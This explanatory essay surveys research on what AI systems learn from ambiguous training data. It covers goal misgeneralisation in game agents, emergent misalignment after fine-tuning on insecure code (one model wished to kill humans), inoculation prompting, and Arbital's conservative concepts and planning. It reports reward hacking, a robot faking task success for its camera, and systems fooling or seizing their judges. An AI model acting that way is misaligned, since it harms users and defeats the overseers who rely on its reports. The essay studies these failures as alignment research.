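An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that in a later rerun with 100,000 training levels, the agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect the agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

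"Run to the right" and "run to the wall" also fitted the training data equally well. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the agent's critic, the component that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic and the part of the agent that chooses actions had learned different rules from the same ambiguous examples, and neither rule was about the coin.

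When just 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agents went for it much more often, and more variety helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level also prevented it. Agents trained this way could find coins anywhere. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, however, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before agents stopped relying on its location.

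*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training is open to this failure if levels that separate the two goals are rare enough. If only one level in a thousand does so, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most about 0.1 per cent of the available reward, which gives training only a weak signal to correct it. The paper proposes minimising the agent's worst shortfall on any kind of level instead, so that rare levels matter as much as common ones. This prevents the failure in theory, but in practice the agents still sometimes learned the wrong goal, though less often with more advanced methods. The method also needs a source of levels that can produce ones separating the two goals, so somebody must have designed it to allow, for example, the coin to move.

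In another game, an agent treated a means as an end. It earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. A value learner could make the same mistake with money, which people mostly want for what it buys.

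### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, including some with unfamiliar colours and shapes. For these agents, shape generally mattered more than colour. Knowing that an agent learned in a maze from pixels is evidently not enough to predict which feature will matter more.

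The agents' choices were still orderly. Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent, and in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. In their model, an object's score is a sum over its features, and training on one goal raises the scores of other objects according to their similarity to it. For example, if a shared shape has a weight of 3 and a shared colour a weight of 1, an agent trained on red crosses will value a blue cross three quarters as much as a red one, and a red ring one quarter as much. The model resembles Nosofsky's exemplar model, but it adds up shared features and has no exponential curve. The agents don't seem to be applying the shortest rule that fits.

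An agent's earlier training also affected what it learned later. Agents trained on a second goal continued to value features of the first, even when the second lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the new goal's other feature gained much less than it would have otherwise. An agent trained on red crosses and then on red rings would therefore value rings less than one whose first goal shared no features with red rings. Two agents can master the same final task and still have different preferences in a new maze because their earlier training differed.

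Brown and Young used one type of network in one type of maze, with a single training run for each agent and at most two goals in succession. A version of their model that ignored goal order predicted the agents' choices almost as well, so in these mazes the order mattered less than which goals the agent had learned.

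## What language models infer from ambiguous value training

Language models start a new task having learned far more than the maze agents had. Developers first train a model to predict an enormous amount of human writing (pretraining), then train it on a much smaller set of examples that show how it should behave (fine-tuning). After pretraining, the model can already write like a careful doctor, a flatterer or a villain, so a few fine-tuning examples may be enough to select one of these characters.

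This changes which rules are short. If a model already has a pattern for harming the people it talks to, "harm the user" is a short rule, like "all odd numbers" in the number example. "Harm the user, but only when writing code" is longer because it adds a condition. Suppose, using invented numbers, that selecting the pattern takes 10 bits and the condition takes another 15. If every training example involves code, both rules fit, and a simplest-rule learner picks the broad one. A model without the pattern would have to build it from scratch, so a narrow habit such as leaving out a security check might take fewer bits. Experiments can test whether fine-tuning has broad effects of this kind.

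### Insecure code and the teaching control

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws. Giordani (2025) recounts in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the models went on to give harmful and toxic answers to questions unrelated to code, and that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. When asked what it would wish for, one model answered that it wanted to kill humans who were dangerous to it. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment and published a later version of the work in *Nature* in 2026.

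The effect is broad but can be fairly rare. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned an Olmo model with 32 billion weights on bad medical advice and asked it Betley's questions. Only 4.48 per cent of its answers were both coherent and misaligned. A model that had adopted the rule "harm the user" would presumably have given such answers much more often.

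Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching or testing a security scanner. They changed only the requests and kept the answers identical to those in the original training set. Fine-tuning on this data did not produce the broad misalignment.

The control tests ambiguity because it changes which explanations fit the same answers. Suppose a helpful assistant slips an unannounced flaw into 1 per cent of its code and a harmful assistant does so in 90 per cent. Each flawed answer to an ordinary request then favours "harmful" by 90 to 1, or about 6.5 bits, so two examples would outweigh a 10-bit penalty on the harmful pattern. But if the user has asked for flawed code, both assistants would supply it, and the example is no evidence either way. A learner that copied only the code would have behaved the same after training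 on either set.

This rules out the model learning only the text of the answers. It does not explain why the effect of the original training set spreads beyond code. "Harmful only when writing code" predicts every flawed answer in the set as well as "harmful" does, so the choice between them depends on the model's inductive bias.

Giordani looked for the same contrast in the gradients, the directions in which training examples would push the model's weights. Examples from the same training set had similar gradients, while examples from different sets had unrelated or opposed ones, even though the answers matched word for word. Giordani subtracted an average from the gradients before comparing them, which may explain the opposition. If the average covers both sets, subtracting it makes the two group averages point in opposite directions, however similar they were before. The result shows that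 the request affects what the model learns, but it doesn't show that the two sets teach opposite things.

Giordani argues that fine-tuning on insecure code wears away earlier safety training, so the pretrained model's behaviour returns. The pretrained and misaligned models gave the harmful wish similar probabilities, both much higher than the safety-trained model did. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted ones caused more. This gives Giordani's explanation some further support, because it is hard to see how a model could infer malice from good chemistry answers.

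Erosion can't be the whole explanation, since the teaching control used the same flawed code and did not have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues also compared the models' harmlessness scores question by question. The misaligned models' scores had an average correlation of only about 0.3 with the pretrained model's, which is lower than we would expect if fine-tuning simply restored the old behaviour.

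### Harmless data with broad effects

Models can draw broad inferences from harmless examples. Betley and colleagues later used the term "weird generalization" for cases in which training on a narrow behaviour leads to a broader one. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to profess unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for recorder solos played out of tune. The model became more likely to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Training on a matching set of popular tastes did not have this effect.

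Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats the odd tastes as a sign of ill intent. It may instead learn to depart from the usual agreeable assistant, and people who write contrarian things about music may also tend to write contrarian things about other subjects. The training labels contained no mention of harm, so someone checking them for dangerous content would have found nothing to remove.

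OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to often use goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The reward that trained ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality happened to favour creature metaphors. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The reward applied only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions.

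Use of the word still depended heavily on context. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. Some of the later spread may not have involved any inference from the Nerdy examples. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in data it used for further fine-tuning, and a model trained directly on ordinary answers that mention goblins can learn to mention them without generalising.

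### Whether a narrow solution is harder to learn

If pretraining makes the broad trait easy to learn, a model should become generally harmful more easily than it becomes harmful in one domain. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing the general and narrow solutions on measures of efficiency and stability. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found the general solution much easier to reach. The simplest-explanation account predicts this result if simplicity is measured by how easily the network reaches a solution instead of by description length.

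Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the step size rose and fell during training, to see whether any run would happen to reach a narrower solution. They looked for pairs of runs in which one model fitted the advice at least as well as the other but behaved noticeably better on unrelated questions. The apparent differences shrank as they evaluated more answers. All the runs may have reached the same solution, or different solutions that were equally broad. But step size is only one thing a developer can change, so the search is weak evidence about how rare narrow solutions are.

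Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested many more settings on five models. They fine-tuned the models to give unsafe answers on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers on that subject and on others, such as DIY. They then converted each rate to a position on the bell curve, where 50 per cent is 0, 84 per cent is 1 and 98 per cent is 2. On this scale the results for each pair of subjects fell close to a straight line:

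z(new subject) = a + b × z(training subject)

Suppose a is -0.8 and b is 0.6. If 50 per cent of a model's medical answers were unsafe, 21 per cent of its DIY answers would be too. If the medical rate were 84 per cent, the DIY rate would be 42 per cent, and if the medical rate were 98 per cent, the DIY rate would be 66 per cent. Training for less time moves a model down the line, so the unsafe behaviour spreads less to DIY only because the model has learned less of it in medicine.

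The slope b barely changed when Mukherjee and colleagues penalised large weights or restricted fine-tuning to a small number of adjustable directions. For one model they tested closely, neither method changed the slope by more than 0.13. This is slight evidence against the view that models learn the broad solution because it needs a smaller change to the network. On that view, a tighter limit on the change should produce more spread for the same amount of learning. However, the limits may have been too loose to matter, and a penalty on large weights doesn't directly measure how far fine-tuning has moved them.

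The part of the network that training could change did matter. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Going from medicine to DIY, the slope was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned only the first three layers and 0.37 when they fine-tuned only the last three. Training the last three gave the lower slope for all ten pairs of subjects. A model can therefore learn unsafe medical advice well but carry it over less to other subjects, so the data do not make broad generalisation inevitable. Restricting the layers did not reduce the spread of sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users. A model that was sycophantic about law was about equally sycophantic about finance, whichever layers were trained.

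### Simplest explanation or similarity

Li and colleagues propose that harmful behaviour spreads to prompts that the model represents as similar to the training data. They reject the idea that a fine-tuned model adopts an evil character. To test their proposal, they recorded a model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text, before any harmful training. They averaged the activations for the training prompts and measured how far the activations for each of 822 other prompts lay from that average. Then they fine-tuned the model and had another language model score its answers to those 822 prompts for evil on a scale from 0 to 100.

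Prompts closer to the training data got worse answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and how evil the answer was averaged -0.73, compared with -0.07 before the harmful training. When Li and colleagues put the same training content into code format instead of a conversation asking for advice, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 per cent. The evaluation questions were conversational, so this fits the similarity account.

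Their other evidence concerns a direction in the model's activations that earlier researchers had linked to misalignment in general. The directions found in models trained on bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those for medical advice and insecure code were nearly orthogonal, at -0.04. Removing the medical direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.28 per cent. These results are inconsistent with a single misalignment direction shared by all these models.

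The correlation between distance and evil score is probably weaker than it sounds. Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, which hides differences between individual prompts, and they reported the layer where the relation was strongest, although they found it in many layers. Question type was also a confound for the advice training sets, though not for insecure code, because open-ended questions lay closer to the training data and leave more room for a harmful answer. Distance barely predicted the effect of small edits to a question. Adding a few random tokens or fragments of text to the end changed the evil score a great deal, but the correlation between these changes and distance was never stronger than -0.12.

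A gradual decline with distance would not rule out the simplest-explanation account, because averaging over several explanations also produces such a decline, as in Tenenbaum's number game. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives 60 per cent weight to "harmful in code", 25 per cent to "harmful in technical matters" and 15 per cent to "harmful in everything". It would be harmful in all of its code, 40 per cent of its answers about plumbing and 15 per cent of its answers about poetry.

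In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use similarity differently, to predict how far a trained behaviour spreads. Most fine-tuning uses a system prompt, a standing instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant". They trained 120 models to show one of four behaviours, including mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts. They then measured how narrow each behaviour stayed by subtracting its average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. Behaviours tended to stay narrower when the training prompt's internal representation was less like that of the model's default character, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models they used. Those learned under prompts close to the default spread to other characters.

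To test whether this was more than a correlation, Zhao and colleagues trained the model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would by default. They then trained it to flatter users under that prompt. The gap between the playful prompt and other prompts was 5.6 points, compared with 26.0 without the preparatory training. For goblins, the gap fell only from 61.9 to 51.3, so closeness to the default is not the only influence.

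These results support something between the simplest-rule and similarity-based accounts. If characters share a common core, a change to the core affects all of them, including some that are very unlike the training context. A learner that generalised only by similarity to the training examples would have no such core. But the core isn't exactly a short explanation of the data either, since the same goblin examples produced narrow or broad behaviour depending on the prompt that came with them.

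### What would tell the two accounts apart

Similarity is the same in both directions, so medicine is as close to sport as sport is to medicine. But when generalisation depends on an explanation of the examples, those from one subject can imply more about other subjects than those from another. Reckless advice about extreme sports fits someone who loves danger, while wrong medical advice suggests someone who doesn't care what happens to the patient, and that indifference implies more about their advice on other subjects.

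Mukherjee and colleagues report slopes in both directions for one model, a small Olmo. Its slope was 0.82 from medicine to extreme sports but 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine. The small Olmo was unusual, since the slope from sports to medicine was between 0.39 and 0.66 in the other four models. The medical examples may also have been more harmful. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) could provide a larger comparison, because it trains models on one value at a time and records how well each value transfers to every other. If training on honesty improved fairness much more than training on fairness improved honesty, distance alone could not explain the difference.

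A more decisive experiment would add good examples from one unrelated domain, such as harmless cookery answers, to the insecure code used to train the model with three explanations. The cookery answers would rule out "harmful in everything", so a learner that weighs explanations should also stop being harmful about poetry, even without training on any poems. A similarity learner should improve on poetry only to the extent that it represents poems and recipes as similar. An extra example likewise affected the two kinds of learner differently in the test with green diamonds and purple circles.

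Such an experiment would need closely matched examples. *An Emergent Mirage*, a 2026 paper on how easily emergent misalignment comes and goes, first found that a few good examples were enough to make a misaligned model behave well again, but then traced most of this rapid recovery to a difference in answer length. Once the lengths matched, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour.

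### Explaining a trait away during training

Whichever account is right, developers can try to influence what a model infers without changing the examples themselves. Tan and colleagues put an instruction asking for the unwanted trait before the training examples, then leave it out when the model is in use. They call this inoculation prompting.

Their simplest experiment deliberately confounds two features. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths questions with every answer rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversation. When each training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. An instruction to use capitals had the reverse effect. In a different training set, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. When only the Spanish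 half came with an instruction, the trained model reliably spoke French.

The same method works on emergent misalignment. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misaligned answers after fine-tuning on insecure code, cheating at tests and the unusual tastes, though the models still learned each narrow behaviour. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the examples less surprising, which leaves less pressure for a general change. In the earlier arithmetic, a flawed answer from an assistant told to be malicious is no evidence about how it behaves by default. Tan and colleagues regard the teaching control as the same kind of inoculation.

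A prompt saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error prevented the broad misalignment, but a placebo with nearly the same wording and no mention of errors did not. This favours the explanation account over one based on similar wording, though not necessarily over one based on similarity in the model's internal states. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the successful prompts may instead work by moving training far from the default character. Measuring how far the placebo moves it would help to decide between these accounts.

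Inoculated models can still produce the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues brought it back with other prompts, including one that was about writing code and never asked for harm. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that did this most strongly put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. This closeness predicted the behaviour's return better than any similarity in wording or meaning. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models.

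A developer must also know which trait to inoculate against, much as a teacher of the number concept has to know which wrong numbers to label. The instruction must then elicit that trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to draw out bad advice often failed, possibly because the models' safety training made them refuse. Asking for "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better than the alternatives, but the concept alone would not have suggested that wording.

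Other methods act on the network directly. Casademunt and colleagues' concept ablation fine-tuning intervenes on the model's activations during training to keep an unwanted concept out of what it learns. Zhao and colleagues instead penalise the model for changing the probabilities it gives to responses in its reference character. They tested this on reward hacking, where a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. The penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent under every prompt they tried, and the model kept its accuracy gains. This is good evidence that a model can learn narrowly when training also holds its default character in place, though this only helps if that character was worth preserving.

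### Giving the reason along with the example

Anthropic takes these broad effects into account in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues warn that a model taught always to recommend professional help when people discuss emotional topics, even in unusual cases where this doesn't help the person, might conclude that it is "the kind of entity that cares more about covering" itself than about meeting the person's needs.

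The unusual cases make this inference reasonable. Most of the time, a caring adviser and a self-protective one would both suggest a professional, so the labels fit either motive. When a referral does the person no good, only the self-protective adviser would insist on it, so each such example is evidence against care as the motive. A trainer who adds these examples to make the rule more consistent therefore teaches the wrong value more clearly. Askell and colleagues prefer to explain their rules and cultivate judgement, though they keep a few absolute prohibitions. They describe the claim about broad effects as their current understanding, and the example is hypothetical.

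Some evidence suggests that explanations help. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that demonstrations of good behaviour were often insufficient. One intervention reduced misbehaviour in agent tasks but not in separate automated audits. Teaching the model to explain why some actions were better than others worked better. So did training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AI systems behaving admirably, although neither looked like the tests. These stories should have done little if training helps only on cases that resemble the examples, though the model may internally represent the stories and tests as similar even though their text differs. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also reports that training on reasons improved generalisation in small models learning habits such as putting answers in a box or showing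 concern for animals.

In another method, model spec midtraining, a model reads many artificial documents about its intended values and the reasons for them before it sees any examples of good behaviour. Anthropic describes this as a response to demonstrations that leave the intended lesson unclear. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that models trained this way followed their intended values better, even in situations absent from training.

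A model that learns to praise cream cheese might do so because it values affordable food or because it values American things. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the method, gave six models documents that linked cream cheese either to affordability or to America, and then fine-tuned them on praise for cream cheese. If the documents change what a model infers from the praise, the two together should have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a model favours American things in 20 per cent of its answers, and that this rises to 35 per cent after the documents alone and stays at 20 per cent after the praise alone. If both together give 35 per cent, the documents have only made the model more pro-American. If they give 50 per cent, the documents have also changed what the model learned from the praise.

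The researchers found strong evidence of the simple effect and only weak evidence of the other effect, with large differences between models. They could not replicate the original method exactly because some of its data and scoring code were unavailable. But their distinction also applies to the more favourable results. A model that behaves better after reading about its values may have learned those values from the reading, but may still draw the wrong lesson from the next set of ambiguous examples.

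## Concepts that are both simple and narrow

Developers who can't tell which lesson a system will draw from ambiguous examples can still influence which kind of mistake it makes. A learner that accepts as few new cases as possible will reject some good ones but also accept fewer bad ones. Arbital calls a concept conservative if its boundary is fairly simple and it admits as few cases as possible. In the number example, where 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in and 4, 14 and 28 are out, "odd numbers from 3 to 19" is conservative. "All odd numbers" is simpler but admits 999. A list of the four positive examples is narrower, but it is useless to a system that has to produce another member because it admits nothing new.

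A commenter on Arbital's page asked whether this just means a simple classifier that tries hard to avoid false positives (cases it wrongly accepts). Yudkowsky replied that people want every classifier to avoid false positives, so the description is uninformative without saying how. Another comment offered a formula that penalises false positives 100 times as heavily as false negatives. But training can count false positives only among labelled cases. The rule "all odd numbers" accepts none of the negative examples 4, 14 and 28, so the heavier penalty has no effect on it. To reject 999, the learner needs a penalty that also counts unlabelled cases.

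### Burritos and screwdrivers

Arbital's test case is the burrito problem. A system has to make a real burrito, not a lookalike, that is safe to eat. People show it five burritos and five other things. None of the ten is poisonous, so "not poisonous" doesn't help to separate the two groups, and a simplest-rule learner leaves it out of its rule.

The people could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin and label it "out". The learner would then exclude botulinum toxin, but perhaps not ricin. If they added a burrito with ricin, it might still accept one with radioactive iodine-131. To make a simplest-rule learner safe, they would have to think of every poison. Finding five harmless burritos is much easier, and the hope described on Arbital is that those could be enough for a conservative learner.

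A concept could be both simple and narrow because one short clause can exclude many things. Suppose the system records which of 1,000 substances a burrito contains, and the five example burritos contain 40 of them in total. Banning one named poison halves the number of possible recipes and takes about 10 bits, enough to pick one substance out of 1,000. The clause "only substances found in the examples" may take few additional bits if the learner can refer to its stored examples, and it halves the number of recipes 960 times. It also excludes poisons that the people have never heard of, as long as the system records them. It doesn't limit amounts, so the concept would need further bounds to exclude a lethal dose of salt.

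The concept must still include a sixth burrito whose exact molecules differ from those of the first five. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues make the same point about screwdrivers in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A system sees detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make a screwdriver. People want a fairly average one, but the simplest concept may include extremely small screwdrivers, which are cheaper to make. If the concept covers only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers, the system may report that it can't make any, because it can't copy one to the precision of the scan.

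In one familiar technique that aims at average results, an "actor" network makes objects and a "critic" network tries to tell them from the real examples. Taylor and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because noticing a difference is often easier than avoiding one. If the system doesn't have the exact shades of paint used in the examples, the critic will reject every screwdriver the actor makes.

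### A charge for every accepted case

A learner can balance simplicity against narrowness by choosing the hypothesis h with the lowest total cost:

Cost(h) = c × E(h) + L(h) + λ × V(h)

E(h) is the number of training labels that h gets wrong, L(h) is its length in bits, and V(h) is its volume, meaning the number of cases it accepts. The designer chooses the weights c and λ. With the bit lengths used earlier and numbers from 1 to 100, the four hypotheses have these costs:

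| Hypothesis | Bits | Numbers accepted | Cost at λ = 0 | Cost at λ = 0.5 | Cost at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 4 | 50 | 4 | 29 | 54 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 18 | 9 | 18 | 22.5 | 27 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 22 | 7 | 22 | 25.5 | 29 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 22 | 4 | 22 | 24 | 26 |

All four candidates fit the labels, so E(h) is zero for each. If these are the only candidates, the learner picks "all odd numbers" when λ is below about 0.34, "odd numbers from 3 to 19" when λ is between about 0.34 and 0.8, and the list when λ is 0.8 or higher.

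The learner never chooses the primes here, because the list is just as short and accepts fewer numbers. If the person also labels 7, 11 and 17 as in, the list grows to about 34 bits and accepts the same seven numbers as "primes from 3 to 19", so the learner never chooses the list. Instead, it switches from the bounded odd numbers to the primes when λ passes 2. A few more positive examples therefore let the designer set λ much higher without the learner choosing a list.

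If λ is too high compared with c, the learner starts rejecting positive examples. Shortening "odd numbers from 3 to 19" to "odd numbers from 3 to 13" gets the label for 19 wrong, which adds c to the total penalty, but accepts three fewer numbers, which subtracts 3λ. Further positive examples near 19 would each add another c to the shorter rule's penalty, and enough of them would move the boundary back up.

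The Bayesian learner's total, L(h) + n log2|h|, also penalises both length and volume. It weights volume by the number of examples, n, which is justified if the person drew them at random from the concept. A designer who sets λ directly doesn't need that assumption, but has to choose the size of the penalty without guidance from the data.

### Estimating volume

Counting accepted cases is easy for numbers up to 100 and for a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of simple tests to the features. If a tree accepts every picture in which one chosen pixel is darker than level 64 out of 256, it accepts exactly a quarter of all pictures.

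There is no such shortcut for a neural network, and testing it on random pictures hardly helps. A concept that covers half the range of each of 100 features takes up about one part in 10^30 of the space, so a billion random cases would almost certainly miss it. They would also miss a concept a thousand times larger, so the estimated size of both would be zero.

One proposal is to shrink the space first with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuild the picture from it. If the classifier works on the compressed version, a program can search inwards from many directions until it hits the accepted region, much as a laser scanner maps an object's surface. Gaps inside the region hardly matter if it is roughly ball-shaped, because a ball in many dimensions has almost all its volume near the surface. In 100 dimensions, the outermost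 3 per cent of the radius holds 95 per cent of the volume.

The computation still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A grid with ten positions along each dimension has 10^20 points in 20 dimensions. Small errors also grow. Overestimating the radius by 1 per cent in 100 dimensions makes the volume 2.7 times too large, though penalising the logarithm of volume would reduce that to an error of about 1.4 bits. More seriously, the accepted region may have thin spikes, or separate pieces far from the examples, which a coarse scan would miss and an optimiser might find. The compression can also hide differences. Training only on harmless burritos does not reward an autoencoder for keeping information about ricin, so it may give a poisoned burrito the same compressed description as a safe one.

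### Most burrito-like or most probably a burrito

Paul Christiano thought that a system might not need an explicit preference for narrow concepts. In his Arbital comment *To me, the most natural way* (2016), he suggested giving the system a probability distribution over what "burrito" means. The system would then make the thing most likely to be a burrito, which may differ from the most burrito-like thing.

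The number example shows why this could work. Each of the four hypotheses contains the next one, so 7 fits three of them while 999 fits only "all odd numbers". Whatever weights the hypotheses have, 7 is at least as likely as 999 to belong. A system that picks the most likely number therefore stays near the examples even if it strongly prefers short rules, as long as it gives the narrower hypotheses some weight. But if short rules have nearly all the weight, 7 is only slightly more likely than 999, and a system that weighed probability against effort might still choose 999 because it was slightly easier to produce.

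Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that the two methods are equivalent. Suppose the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative ones are stale. To be as sure as possible that its output counts as a burrito, the system might remove every trace of staleness, or go even further in that direction and produce something unlike any real burrito. Including the hypothesis that something too fresh isn't a burrito might prevent this. The system might also learn how people recognise burritos, then build an odd object whose appearance makes them certain that it is one. Yudkowsky accepted that a rich enough set of hypotheses might make Christiano's method conservative in practice, but thought that building in narrowness directly might be easier for systems not far above human ability.

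Three days later, Christiano (2016), in *It seems critical to distin...*, distinguished two situations. In the first, people hope that the system will extend "burrito" to new cases as they intended, which Christiano felt hopeless about. In the second, "burrito" means whatever a particular evaluation process would identify as one, given enough time, and people can run that process. A system that can learn "definitely a burrito" will then earn high rewards by making definite burritos, so it can learn to be careful without anyone adding a volume penalty.

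Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a rating machine that knew about every poison and that the system couldn't seize. Christiano answered that it depends on whether the judge has to be extremely powerful or just somewhat more powerful than the burrito maker. If people evaluate only 1 per cent of the burritos, the judge can use 50 times as much computing per burrito as the maker, and judging will still take only half as much computing overall as making. He thought a modestly stronger judge would probably be enough, but called finding a winning strategy for it the biggest open problem in the approach.

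Christiano's argument makes explicit conservatism less necessary if a good judge exists. But evaluating 1 per cent of the burritos trains the system without protecting the people who eat the other 99 per cent. If one bad burrito could cause a catastrophe, the system has to be careful before the judge sees its first mistake. A narrow concept could make it this careful without a judge that recognises every poison.

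In the comments on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, the two also disagreed about how to divide the work. One argued that hand-coding has a poor record compared with learning, so researchers should first turn each safety problem into a learning problem and then find out which ones are hard. The other replied that simple systems might handle toy versions perfectly because the test cases resemble the training cases, and nobody would discover that the systems fail on less similar cases until it mattered.

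### Where a narrow boundary can fail

A poisoned burrito can produce the same photograph as a safe one, so Arbital says that the concept's boundary has to enclose the causes of what the system observes. A narrow concept of burrito *pictures* would still admit poisoned burritos. A comment on *Open subproblems* relays an example from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. A robot learned from demonstrations to recognise when a block was in a slot, and then held the block where it only appeared on camera to be in the slot. Giving the robot information about its joint positions apparently solved the problem.

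Taylor and colleagues sketch a more general remedy. The system describes each state of the world by a few features that help it predict later observations, and scores a state by how close its features are to those of a state known to be good. A sandwich and a printed picture of one may look the same now, but they look different once the camera moves. Similarly, a poisoned burrito differs from a safe one because whoever eats it will fall ill. However, a system could connect its sensors to a virtual world in which every later observation is also right. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest using only features that change slowly. Just before the system enters the virtual world, it can still discover that there is no sandwich, so the features of that state are far from those of the good state, and they can't change enough in one step to match. Taylor and colleagues say that this approach needs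 much more work.

Even a boundary around the right causes may enclose a few harmful burritos, and a thorough search for the cheapest design will find one if poison saves money. Arbital acknowledges this danger and suggests treating a case as exceptional if it is the only one inside the boundary with some special property that the search was looking for. But the system's choice of a design may itself make that design special, and the test would then reject every plan.

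A weaker search reduces the danger. A quantiliser, which Taylor proposed in 2015, chooses at random from the best 1 per cent of a base distribution of actions. This makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 100 times that of an action drawn from the whole distribution. The hard part is finding a base distribution that is safe to draw from and whose best 1 per cent is good enough to do the task.

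Narrow concepts also exclude good things that are new. A burrito with an unfamiliar filling may be delicious, and a screwdriver with an unusual grip may be better for people with arthritis. Narrow moral concepts can preserve injustice. If the positive examples of a fair election all came from the early nineteenth century, the narrowest simple concept that covered them would probably exclude elections in which women could vote.

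How bad this is depends on the task. Arbital proposes conservative concepts for systems that carry out limited tasks, such as making one burrito, and people remain free to try new fillings themselves. The loss would be enormous if a system shaped society according to a conservative concept of a good outcome. A comment on *Open subproblems* adds that a conservative system would be at a significant disadvantage to one without such limits, so developers would have a reason to loosen them.

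Taylor and colleagues also question whether "conservative" names one natural property. People can recognise a concept that is neither as simple nor as small as possible, but there may be many ways to fall between these extremes. In the number example, the result depends on λ. In the burrito example, it also depends on the features, since a concept that is narrow about ingredients may be broad about temperature. Two careful designers could therefore draw different boundaries without either making an error. The idea is still useful, because both boundaries might exclude ricin, but calling a concept conservative doesn't guarantee any particular exclusion.

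### Conservative planning

A harmful process could still produce a harmless burrito. Conservative planning applies the same idea to the steps the system takes. The system prefers plans that resemble ones people have already approved, or the way such things usually come about. It would buy ingredients and cook them instead of building molecular machinery to assemble a burrito. In another of Arbital's examples, a system watches human players move around in a video game and then has to get a box to the end of a room. It can fly, but under a conservative plan it stays on the ground because the players did.

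This gives some protection against mistakes elsewhere. Suppose engineers tell a system to avoid large effects on the world, but their measure of "large" has a loophole that lets the system turn all nearby matter into pink cars. Some of the steps involved, such as taking stars apart for material, are unlike anything people have approved, so a conservative planner would not take them automatically.

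A planner that keeps to ordinary methods can still choose a bad one. Arbital returns to the system that seeks smiles and supposes that it has both a narrow concept and a conservative planner. The concept excludes molecular smiley faces, because every smile in the examples belonged to a person who was enjoying something. The planner invents no new drugs, but it might give people heroin, which already exists and makes them smile. Arbital claims only that this outcome is closer to what people wanted.

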